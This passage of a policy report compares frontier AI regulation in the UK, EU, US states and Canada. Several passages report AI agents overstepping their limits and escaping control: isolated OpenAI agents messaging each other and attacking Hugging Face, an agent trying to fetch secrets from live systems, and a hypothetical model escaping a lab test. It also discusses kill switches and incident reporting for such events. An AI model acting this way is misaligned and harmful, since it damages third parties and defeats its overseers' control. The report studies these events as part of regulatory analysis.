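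| Require incident reports | No | Yes, "without undue delay" | Yes: within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Order independent audits | No | Not in the Act, though its code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases | Illinois, every year from 2028 |
| Protect whistleblowers | General employment law only | Yes, for reports of breaches of the Act | California has specific protection |
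| Stop or recall a model | No | Yes | No |
| Impose penalties | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones |
| Who is covered | – | Strictest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Mainly developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
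| Start | – | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | California January 2026, New York and Illinois January 2027 |

The EU bases its threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because computing power is a rough guide to ability. California uses the same measure but sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and adds the revenue test for its heavier duties.

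The AI Act gives the Commission the strongest powers in the table, including the power to make a developer withdraw a model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for frontier models only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will do so. It is also still building up its testing. In its July 2026 action plan, summarised in Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*, it promises support for an EU capacity to evaluate models in 2027. The EU therefore got its legal powers before building up its testing capacity, while the UK did the reverse.

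The American state laws rely mostly on public disclosure. California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but requires the developer to publish it and fines those that don't follow theirs. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the state has opened registration for the developers the act will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

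Small fines weaken these laws. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU could fine the same company at least 15 times as much. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that expected to earn far more by launching a month early, though the bad publicity might.

Britain's general whistleblowing law protects workers who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. It would cover some warnings about AI. But because no British law sets safety duties for frontier models, an engineer in London can report fewer kinds of breach than one in San Francisco.

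### What the existing regulators can do

British ministers prefer to regulate how people use AI. The data protection regulator covers personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition and consumer protection, Ofcom covers communications and online safety, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers finance. They can impose large fines under their own laws. The maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for data protection, and £18 million or 10% for online safety, whichever is higher in each case.

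The British launch of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, shows how the system works in practice. On 16 November 2026 the four regulators told ministers in a joint letter that they expected companies to meet the relevant rules before launching such agents and to recheck their compliance after each major change. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta had changed its consumer terms by 24 November after talks with the competition regulator. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the data protection regulator.

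These regulators can examine uses of a product that a model test would miss. If Muse starts to help users apply for loans, Meta may need authorisation as a credit broker. If it reads a user's inbox, it also processes the data of people who have never used Muse. A specialist in financial or privacy law is likely to spot these problems before AISI does.

However, these regulators' powers apply only when AI is used in their field. None of the four has a general power to make Meta submit the underlying model for a hacking test, or to delay a model because it could help someone grow a pathogen. Some uses have no regulator; the Tony Blair Institute gave educational technology as an example in 2024.

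In March 2026 the House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or that nobody has assessed for that risk. The government opposed the change, partly because it would reach only companies based in the UK, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. Peers also backed a government proposal to give ministers a broad power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed the offence, objected that the government's version "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". That power would not cover a model that is dangerous for reasons other than illegal content.

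### The AI law promised in 2024

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By September it was drafting a bill that, according to media reports, would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding.

The main commitments came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and decide what to do if a model crossed one. The Tony Blair Institute called these commitments sensible but warned that not all would translate easily into law. One difficulty is that each company chooses its own threshold, so a law that simply made the promises binding would hold careless companies to looser standards than cautious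 ones.

The institute also advised the government not to rush, and no bill appeared in 2024 or 2025. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records that in February 2026 an MP asked whether the next King's Speech would revive the idea, and the committee's chair ruled the question irrelevant to the bill under discussion. The speech, on 13 May, carried over a cybersecurity bill from the previous session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). In July a peer asked when AI regulation would arrive. According to Hansard, the minister pointed to a different measure, a "regulation for growth Bill", and said that the government would "legislate where we need to".

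Frustrated members of Parliament have acted on their own. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting the "precursors" of such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, which this one lacks. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has separately called for an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

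Ministers' statements have gone back and forth. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every major Western frontier model. A month later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI.

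At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is probably not committing a crime. Copyright law protects authors, so it would not stop a developer that had paid for its training material from building a dangerous model.

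On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that passing a law would not make the risks go away.

These statements are compatible, since a government can be willing to legislate without thinking the time has come. But ministers have not said what evidence would show that it has. The September gap in AISI's access was a fairly strong candidate for such evidence under the test Narayan set in August.

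### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the nearest thing to an AI safety law that the government is putting through Parliament. It would update 2018 rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and health, to protect their computer systems. It would extend those rules to larger data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" whose failure would disrupt an essential service.

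An organisation covered by the bill would have to tell its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre about a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). The bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It would also let ministers direct regulators and companies to take specific measures against a cyber threat to national security.

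The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The Lords added a clause on AI agents that autumn, and MPs debated the bill again in late November. It had not become law by early December. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reported that ministers were still planning another amendment, which would require a review of whether the rules should cover government services. Pinsent Masons reports that putting the bill into practice after it passes could take until 2029.

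The government did not want an AI clause at first, and in February Narayan declined to add AI-specific reporting because the bill did not single out any other cause of incidents. This was reasonable at the time, since a hospital whose computers fail needs help whatever the cause. But that summer, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The cause now mattered because, to prevent a repeat, investigators would need to know how the agents had escaped.

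On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, reduce AI risks to essential services, and review serious incidents properly. A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

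### Who would have to report?

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, had already criticised the October announcement, telling ITPro that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and that it might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services, and not to the AI companies.

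The clause that followed would give ministers a new power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to Miller in *Cyber security*. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Reporting a near miss would still be voluntary. HelmGuard, where Miller works, once caught one of the AI agents it monitors in its own business trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report.

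Smith (2026) reads the clause the opposite way in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish them for refusing. In her account, if an energy company relied on an American model, for example, a regulator might designate the model's developer as a critical supplier and bring it under the bill.

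That is possible in principle. The government's examples of critical suppliers are makers of diagnostic tests for the NHS and of chemicals for water companies, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, and a power station might come to depend on an AI model just as heavily. But a regulator would first have to designate the developer as a critical supplier, and the regulator's main concern would be the power station's security. The minister did not give an example, which suggests that the government had not decided how far the clause reached. Smith is right that a power this vague needed more scrutiny than it got.

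Two hypothetical cases illustrate Polo's objection. In the first, a water company uses an AI agent to run its pumps, and the agent shuts down a treatment works. The water company must report this within 24 hours, but the agent's developer doesn't have to unless a regulator has designated it. In the second, the same model escapes from a test at the developer's laboratory and reaches the water company's login page before someone stops it. Nobody has to report this incident. The second case is closer to what happened in the summer of 2026, and only the developer knows all the facts.

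Ministers could fix this by making developers report serious incidents and near misses involving any model they offer in the UK, wherever the incident occurs. California's law already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, so sending a copy of the report to the UK would take them little extra work. The rules would need to define a near miss clearly, because agents break minor rules so often that a regulator could receive more reports than it can handle. A sensible minimum would be any case in which an agent gets outside its permitted environment or into someone else's system.

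### Stronger powers that ministers have resisted

Several peers tried to use the bill to give AISI legal powers. A UK Parliament amendment paper lists a proposal from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Lord Tarassenko proposed three more amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience with a wider remit, which the government has rejected.

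Sobel proposed a "kill switch" that would let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres in a catastrophic emergency. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, and they could challenge an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. When Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar switch in the Lords, the government replied that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

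The government has a point, since a switch in Slough would not affect a model running in Texas, and a shutdown could cut off hospitals that share the data centre. But the switch would help against an agent running on British computers, and a minister with no legal power would have to improvise during an emergency. The government may partly agree. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

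### Reasons to wait

Reynolds made the government's case in December, after the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, suggested that developers must allow independent tests of their models. He said it would be "counterproductive" if Britain made testing compulsory and lost access to frontier models as a result. In his view, a country with rules but "no one to regulate" is no better off than one with developers but no rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

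This worry is serious because a company that now sends engineers to discuss a weakness might send lawyers instead, and British hospitals and businesses would lose useful tools if a developer left.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. She presents this as a drawback of regulation, but Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The four-percentage-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect the AI Act might have, though other European rules probably account for some of it.

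Investment is another reason to delay an AI law. The government wants Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned in October against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Yet the government's promise of an AI law in July 2024 evidently did not deter all investors, since private investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since then.

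The need for flexibility is a better argument. A law written around the hacking tests of 2024 would already be useless, because the newest models solve nearly all of them. Parliament can reduce this problem by putting duties in the act and leaving the tests and thresholds to rules that officials can update. This would give ministers a lot of power, which was Baroness Kidron's complaint about the Online Safety Act amendment, so Parliament should insist on voting on major changes.

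### Reasons to act

The first reason to act is that Britain has already lost access once, even though it had not passed a law. The second is that AISI's findings are not legally binding.

The government also wants other countries to accept duties it has not imposed at home. Andy Burnham's proposed international agreement would have developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Other governments may reasonably ask why Britain has not started with its own law. California passed its law without waiting for other governments, which weakens any reply from Burnham that one country can't do this alone.

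Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing has much less force against incident reports, published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection, which California already requires of the large American developers. A company is unlikely to leave Britain over a report it has already written for the state government. Parliament could impose these duties first, with fines based on turnover, and learn how developers respond.

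Compulsory testing could follow as a reserve power. Parliament would legislate for it now, but ministers would bring it into force against a developer only if that developer stopped cooperating. Nothing would change for companies that voluntarily show AISI their models, and a company thinking of stopping would know that ministers could compel it to continue. A nervous minister might never use the power, so Parliament could require the minister to explain publicly within, say, 30 days why they had not used it against a developer that withdrew from testing.

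### How far a British law would reach

A British law is easiest to enforce against a company with people and property in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a regulator could inspect its offices and collect a fine. California has the same advantage with three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters there.

Parliament can also set conditions for selling to British customers, wherever the seller is. The EU's AI Act works this way for the EU market, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do the same for data centre services delivered in the UK, including those run by foreign companies. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A developer that disliked the condition could leave, but it would lose its British customers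 to rivals.

Conditions of sale do not cover models that nobody sells in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1 or models that developers keep for internal use. The photo agency Getty Images ran into a similar limit when it sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Getty dropped that part of its case because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. A British law on how companies train models would have little effect on training done abroad.

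Open models are even harder to regulate. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a British regulator could order companies in the UK to stop hosting it, but people would keep the copies they already had. American export controls could also forbid what a British law required.

A national law would therefore work best for products with many British customers and for what developers must disclose about them, and worst for unreleased models in foreign laboratories, which may be the most dangerous kind. For those models, Britain needs information from the government of the country where the laboratory is located.

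## Canada's attempts to legislate

Canada drafted most of the powers that Britain lacks but never enacted them. Its 2022 bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have let a minister demand a company's records, order an audit and shut down an AI system, and amendments proposed in 2023 would have extended the bill to frontier models. The bills the government introduced in June 2026 deal with chatbots, social media and privacy, and would give it much less control over frontier models.

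### What AIDA required in 2022

AIDA covered anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in trade between provinces or countries. It exempted federal institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

Each company had to assess whether its system was "high-impact". If it was, the company had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, then monitor whether its measures worked (McCarthy Tétrault, *The Dawn of AI Law*). It also had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to a person, damage to a person's property, or economic loss (BLG, 2022).

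The minister could demand a company's basic records at any time, but could demand more detailed ones only with reasonable grounds to believe that the system could cause harm or biased output. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules, the minister could require an audit at the company's expense and then order the company to fix whatever the audit found. The minister could also, without an audit, order a company to stop using or supplying a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could file that order in the Federal Court, which made it enforceable like a court's own order.

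According to Blakes, a new AI and Data Commissioner would have supported the minister in enforcing the act.

A company that breached its duties under the act risked a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences, for which individuals could also go to prison. One of these offences was knowingly or recklessly supplying a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. Another, according to Gilbert + Tobin, was supplying a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss, if the loss occurred.

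### The 2023 amendments

The 2022 text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In November 2023 the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent MPs a long set of amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order
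- identifying people from biometric data, or judging their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which another law already covered
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

None of these classes covers hacking, biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, the dangers that AISI opened that same month to study. The amendments dealt with frontier models through a separate category, the "general-purpose system", which is designed for many uses, including some that nobody had thought of during development.

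Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures against it and test whether those measures worked. The developer would also have had to build in features for human oversight and make its best efforts to let people recognise AI-generated output. A qualified outside party would then have had to check that the developer had done all this. If a later change created new risks or weakened the protections, the changed system would have counted as a new one.

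The company running the system also had duties after release. If it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm, or that its protections against serious harm didn't work, it had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, it had to report to the commissioner and stop the system until it had fixed the problem. According to the minister's notes, this included near misses, in which only luck or outside intervention had prevented serious harm.

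*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) marks the changes against the original text and shows how much power they would have moved from the minister to the commissioner. The commissioner would have gained the power to enter business premises, copy data, and test an AI system or have someone else test it. The minister could have requested an audit, but the commissioner would have had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. The minister would have kept the power to order repairs and shutdowns.

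### One frontier model under AIDA

Suppose that AIDA had been in force in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 even though AISI had found ways round its safeguards.

Under the 2022 text, Anthropic's duties and the minister's powers would have depended almost entirely on whether the regulations made Fable 5 a high-impact system. If they didn't, Anthropic would have had to record why it concluded that the model was not high-impact, and the minister could not have ordered the company to stop supplying it.

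The amended text would clearly have covered Fable 5 as a general-purpose system. Anthropic would have needed the impact assessment, the safeguard tests and the outside check before launching the model in Canada. No government body would have had a right to examine the model before release, and Anthropic would not have needed permission to release it.

AISI's findings would then have given Anthropic grounds to suspect that its protections were inadequate. Under a strict reading, the amended text might have required the company to take Fable 5 offline until it had fixed them. But AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, so the same reading could have required every frontier chatbot in Canada to go offline. Anthropic would presumably have replied that its other layers of protection still kept the risk of serious harm low, and the text allowed the company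 to make that assessment first. The regulations would have had to specify how much skill and effort it must take to bypass a safeguard for it to count as effective.

If the commissioner had disagreed with Anthropic's assessment, an audit could have included tests of the model. Canada had no government team ready to run them, because CAISI opened less than two months before the bill died. After the audit, the minister could have ordered Anthropic to fix any breach of the act, or to withdraw the model if it could not comply. Without an audit, a shutdown order would have required a serious risk of imminent and serious harm. That emergency power was better suited to a model already attacking hospitals than to one that might help someone make a pathogen a year later.

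The fines would have been large enough to matter. A hypothetical developer with C$20 billion in annual revenue could have been fined C$600 million for breaking its basic duties, hundreds of times New York's maximum for a first violation.

AIDA would have done less about unreleased models. The amended duties would have applied only once a company had put a system on the market or into use in trade, and according to Champagne's notes, companies would not have had to show compliance during research and development. The act would probably not have covered a model that a developer used only in its own research, or Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. For released models, though, the duty to report near misses went further than anything the British government has proposed.

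### Why the bill failed

AIDA lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, as did the government's other unfinished bills. By then it had been before Parliament for two and a half years, and much of that delay was due to its design and the government's handling of it.

The bill's worst problem was vagueness. One MP complained in the Commons that it defined a high-impact system as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system, and left those criteria to later regulations. The MP asked, "When will we know what the bill means?", according to openparliament.ca.

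The government answered that AI changes quickly and that regulations are easier to update than an act. In March 2023 it published a companion document setting out its plans, including a timetable for consultation and regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. In it, the government assured developers that AIDA was not meant "to entrap good faith actors or to chill innovation", as Gowling WLG reported. Sookman (2023), a lawyer, called it a marketing document that left the fundamental criticisms unanswered. Flexibility was a good reason to leave technical thresholds to regulations, but not to omit which systems the law would cover. The seven classes fixed that omission 17 months after the government tabled the bill.

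The government also consulted the public too late. It held no public consultation on AIDA before tabling it, so people outside government first debated its basic design when the bill was already before Parliament. In his letter to MPs, Champagne said the government had since received extensive feedback, most consistently requests for more clarity, and presented the amendments as his response. The amendments did respond to that feedback, but they were so long and closely connected that Champagne advised MPs to review them as a whole, which meant studying what was nearly a new bill.

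Critics also objected that the commissioner would sit in ISED, the department responsible for promoting the AI industry. The government accepted part of this criticism. It had already promised to separate the commissioner's office from the rest of the department, and the amendments gave the commissioner statutory powers of investigation. But the commissioner would still have worked in ISED, and the minister responsible for the industry's growth would have decided whether to shut down an AI product.

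AIDA was also only one part of Bill C-27, which contained a new consumer privacy act and a new tribunal for privacy cases. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented AIDA as part of a larger plan to help Canadians trust digital technology. Privacy and AI overlap because developers train models on personal data, but the bundling tied AIDA's progress to that of two other proposed laws. According to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, the bill did not pass second reading, the Commons vote on its general principles, until 24 April 2023, ten months after its introduction.

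Champagne warned MPs in November 2023 that failing to act would leave AI systems unregulated for "many more years". He was right, but his own government took 17 months to rewrite the bill and then ended the session before Parliament had passed it.

### The voluntary code

In September 2023 the government launched a voluntary code for advanced generative AI to cover the period before AIDA came into force. The code sets out six outcomes for companies to work towards: accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, and validity and robustness.

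Some commitments are specific. A company developing a system for public use promises to assess its possible harms, have third parties audit it before release, and test it with simulated attacks. The company also promises to describe the kinds of data used in training and provide a free way to detect the system's output. After release, companies are supposed to watch for harmful uses and keep a record of incidents.

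The code's first signatories included BlackBerry, Telus and the model developer Cohere. Many of the 46 signatories use or adapt AI rather than train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first to sign, so the code did not initially cover the companies whose models posed the largest risks.

No public body checks whether signatories keep their promises, and the code sets no penalty for breaking them. The commitment to outside audits could have provided some evidence of compliance, but signatories don't have to publish the results. The code may still have helped well-meaning companies work out what good practice looks like. It was a reasonable stopgap, but the law it was meant to lead to was never passed.

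### Tumbler Ridge and the bills of 2026

Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, did not revive AIDA. The AI for All strategy of June 2026 came with an initial C$2.7 billion, according to Gowling WLG. It promised to modernise existing laws, protect users of social media and chatbots, and make AI more transparent. Mondaq's *Canada Proposes Major Reforms To Federal Laws Governing Privacy* describes the bills that followed within days.

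By then the Tumbler Ridge shooting had changed the politics. OpenAI's automated systems and human reviewers had flagged an account linked to the attacker, and the company banned it in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. It decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) recounts that OpenAI has since changed its rules and told federal ministers that it would now refer the same account to the police. The company later found a second account and gave the details to the police.

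In March, ministers were reportedly considering whether to make AI companies report more dangerous users. Some people suggested reviving the Online Harms Act, which had died the same way as AIDA. Geist (2026) argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* that it was a bad fit. The bill covered material that spreads on social media and deliberately excluded private messages and most proactive monitoring. A conversation with a chatbot is private, so applying the bill to it would have meant removing its privacy protections.

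The government instead wrote separate duties for chatbots into Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June. Culture minister Marc Miller cited the shooting when he announced the bill and said OpenAI had made "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

The bill would require companies behind large chatbots to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content. It defines seven categories of harmful content, including content that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm. Companies would also need a procedure for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, and their chatbots could not pose as humans or licensed professionals. Each company would have to publish a safety plan and submit it to a new Digital Safety Commission, as McCarthy Tétrault explains.

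These duties may not have changed what happened in June 2025. OpenAI had detected the danger and closed the account, but it made the mistake of not calling the police. According to Bruno, the bill would require a chatbot to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. A person planning an attack could ignore that advice. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises the opposite worry, that vague duties and heavy penalties would push companies to report innocent people to the police. Parliament could reduce both risks by setting a legal threshold for police referrals, with an exception for emergencies.

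Bill C-36, the privacy bill, followed on 15 June. It would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for children's data, and make organisations explain when they use automated systems for significant decisions about people. The new commission would enforce it with binding orders and fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026).

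Pressure for further legislation grew in September. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Days later, the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall. He did not make clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). No separate bill seems to have appeared by early December.

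C-34 is further along than C-36, the other June bill. The Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can pass the bill. C-36 does not appear to have become law either.

Officials estimated in June that C-34, which contains the chatbot duties, could take a year to pass and that setting up the commission would take another 18 months. On that schedule, the commission would be ready in about December 2028, almost three years after the shooting.

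### What the bills leave out

C-34 regulates chatbots, not the models behind them. To count as a chatbot service, a system has to be publicly accessible in Canada, hold human-like conversations, generate answers that its developer has not fully determined in advance, and be able to simulate a lasting relationship with a user. Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concludes that ChatGPT and Claude meet most of these conditions and that the relationship test is the least certain. An assistant a company provides only to its own staff would probably fall outside the bill.

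Mythos wouldn't be covered either, because the public can't use it. A public chatbot would be, but the seven categories of harmful content don't obviously include instructions for hacking a power station. They might cover instructions for making a weapon if they came with encouragement to use it. The Substack writer arcanistzed argues similarly in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the chatbot duties are narrow, vague and poorly matched to how companies build AI systems.

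The table compares AIDA with the 2026 bills on the seven powers an overseer of frontier models needs. The right-hand column is based on the duties that the government and law firms have described so far, and later regulations could add to them.

| Power | AIDA with the 2023 amendments | C-34 and C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Partly: safety plans and records from large chatbot services, and information about personal data |
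| Test before release | Partly: developers had to test, and an outside party had to check their compliance | None apparent |
| Require incident reports | Yes, including near misses | None apparent for dangerous model behaviour |
| Order independent audits | Yes | None apparent for frontier models |
| Protect whistleblowers | None apparent | None apparent |
| Stop or recall a model | Yes, for serious and imminent danger, or if an audited company could not comply | None apparent |
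| Impose penalties | Up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue | Yes, for breaches of the online safety and privacy duties |

The 2026 bills would therefore do more to help teenagers in distress than to help ministers deal with the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. That is a legitimate choice, since chatbots may already be harming people, but it leaves Canada with almost no new power over the dangers that CAISI is supposed to study.

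Some plaintiffs are asking courts for protections that the bills omit. Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother whose daughter died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, has asked a California court to make OpenAI submit to independent safety audits, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. The court has not tested her allegations. If she wins, Canadians will get this protection from an American court rather than from Parliament.

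### What existing regulators can do

Canada's existing regulators, like Britain's, mostly supervise how organisations use AI. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate a developer that trains a model on Canadians' personal data, and publish findings and recommendations. But the commissioner can't fine private companies or issue binding orders to them, and has asked for these powers for years. C-36 would give them to the new commission instead.

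The financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has more practical influence over its own sector. From May 2027, its guideline on model risk will apply to banks' and insurers' use of AI. If a bank uses a frontier model to help decide who gets a loan, the regulator can ask how the bank tested the model and what happens when the model is wrong. The regulator has no comparable authority over the model's developer, so the bank has to get the answers from a supplier that may be much larger than the bank.

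Health Canada examines medical devices, including those that contain AI, before they go on sale. A company therefore needs approval to sell software that reads scans, but a developer doesn't need it to release a general chatbot that gives medical advice. The amended AIDA would have covered such chatbots, because Champagne's notes list systems that give health advice over the internet as an example of high-impact AI in health care.

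The Competition Bureau can act against misleading marketing, which could include a false claim that a model is safe. This power could be useful against frontier developers because it doesn't depend on which industry a customer uses the model in. However, the bureau would need evidence that the claim was false, and CAISI has not published a test that could supply it.

The amended AIDA would have let its commissioner exchange information with these regulators and make arrangements to support them, a job nobody has now. If AISI told Canada about a flaw in a widely used model, several regulators could each deal with a small part of the problem, but none could order the developer to fix the model.

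### One broad act or several narrow ones?

A broad act can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. AIDA's near-miss duty dates from 2023, before AI agents attacked real companies from inside tests, but it could have applied to some of those attacks. A broad act also gives a company one set of rules and one regulator.

It is hard to write an AI bill that is both broad and clear. AIDA had to cover hiring software, search engines, police tools and frontier models. Each worried different people for different reasons, and every group had a reason to ask for changes. Narrow bills are easier to explain, especially after a tragedy, when the public can see what they are for. But they tend to address the last disaster. C-34 regulates what a chatbot tells a user, and the next disaster may involve an agent that never talks to a member of the public.

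Bill C-34 is a bundle, so Canada has not really tried narrow bills. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, points out that it combines duties for social media, an age limit of 16 for social media accounts, age checks for pornography, rules for chatbots and a powerful new regulator. He compares it with the earlier Online Harms Act, whose contentious speech provisions held back its more widely supported parts until time ran out. C-34 drops the criminal law and human rights provisions that did the most damage, but the age ban has replaced them as a source of conflict. MediaPolicy.ca identifies the ban and the definition of hate as the main issues for amendment, so MPs may approve the chatbot rules without examining them closely.

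The bill is also vague, as AIDA was. It leaves regulations to set which services it covers and how companies should verify ages. One government MP said that settling everything in the text would take 1,500 pages. Geist (2026) found this implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* Geist's view is more convincing, because AIDA's seven classes fit on one page and listing them resolved its critics' most important question.

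Vague legal requirements also put lawful speech at risk. Dehaas argues in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech* that companies facing large fines will filter out lawful answers to be safe. The article cites a study of politicians' and news organisations' Facebook pages in Germany, which found that 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. This doesn't show that the law caused the removals, because Facebook's own rules ban a good deal of legal material. But a company that can't tell what the law requires has a reason to block too much.

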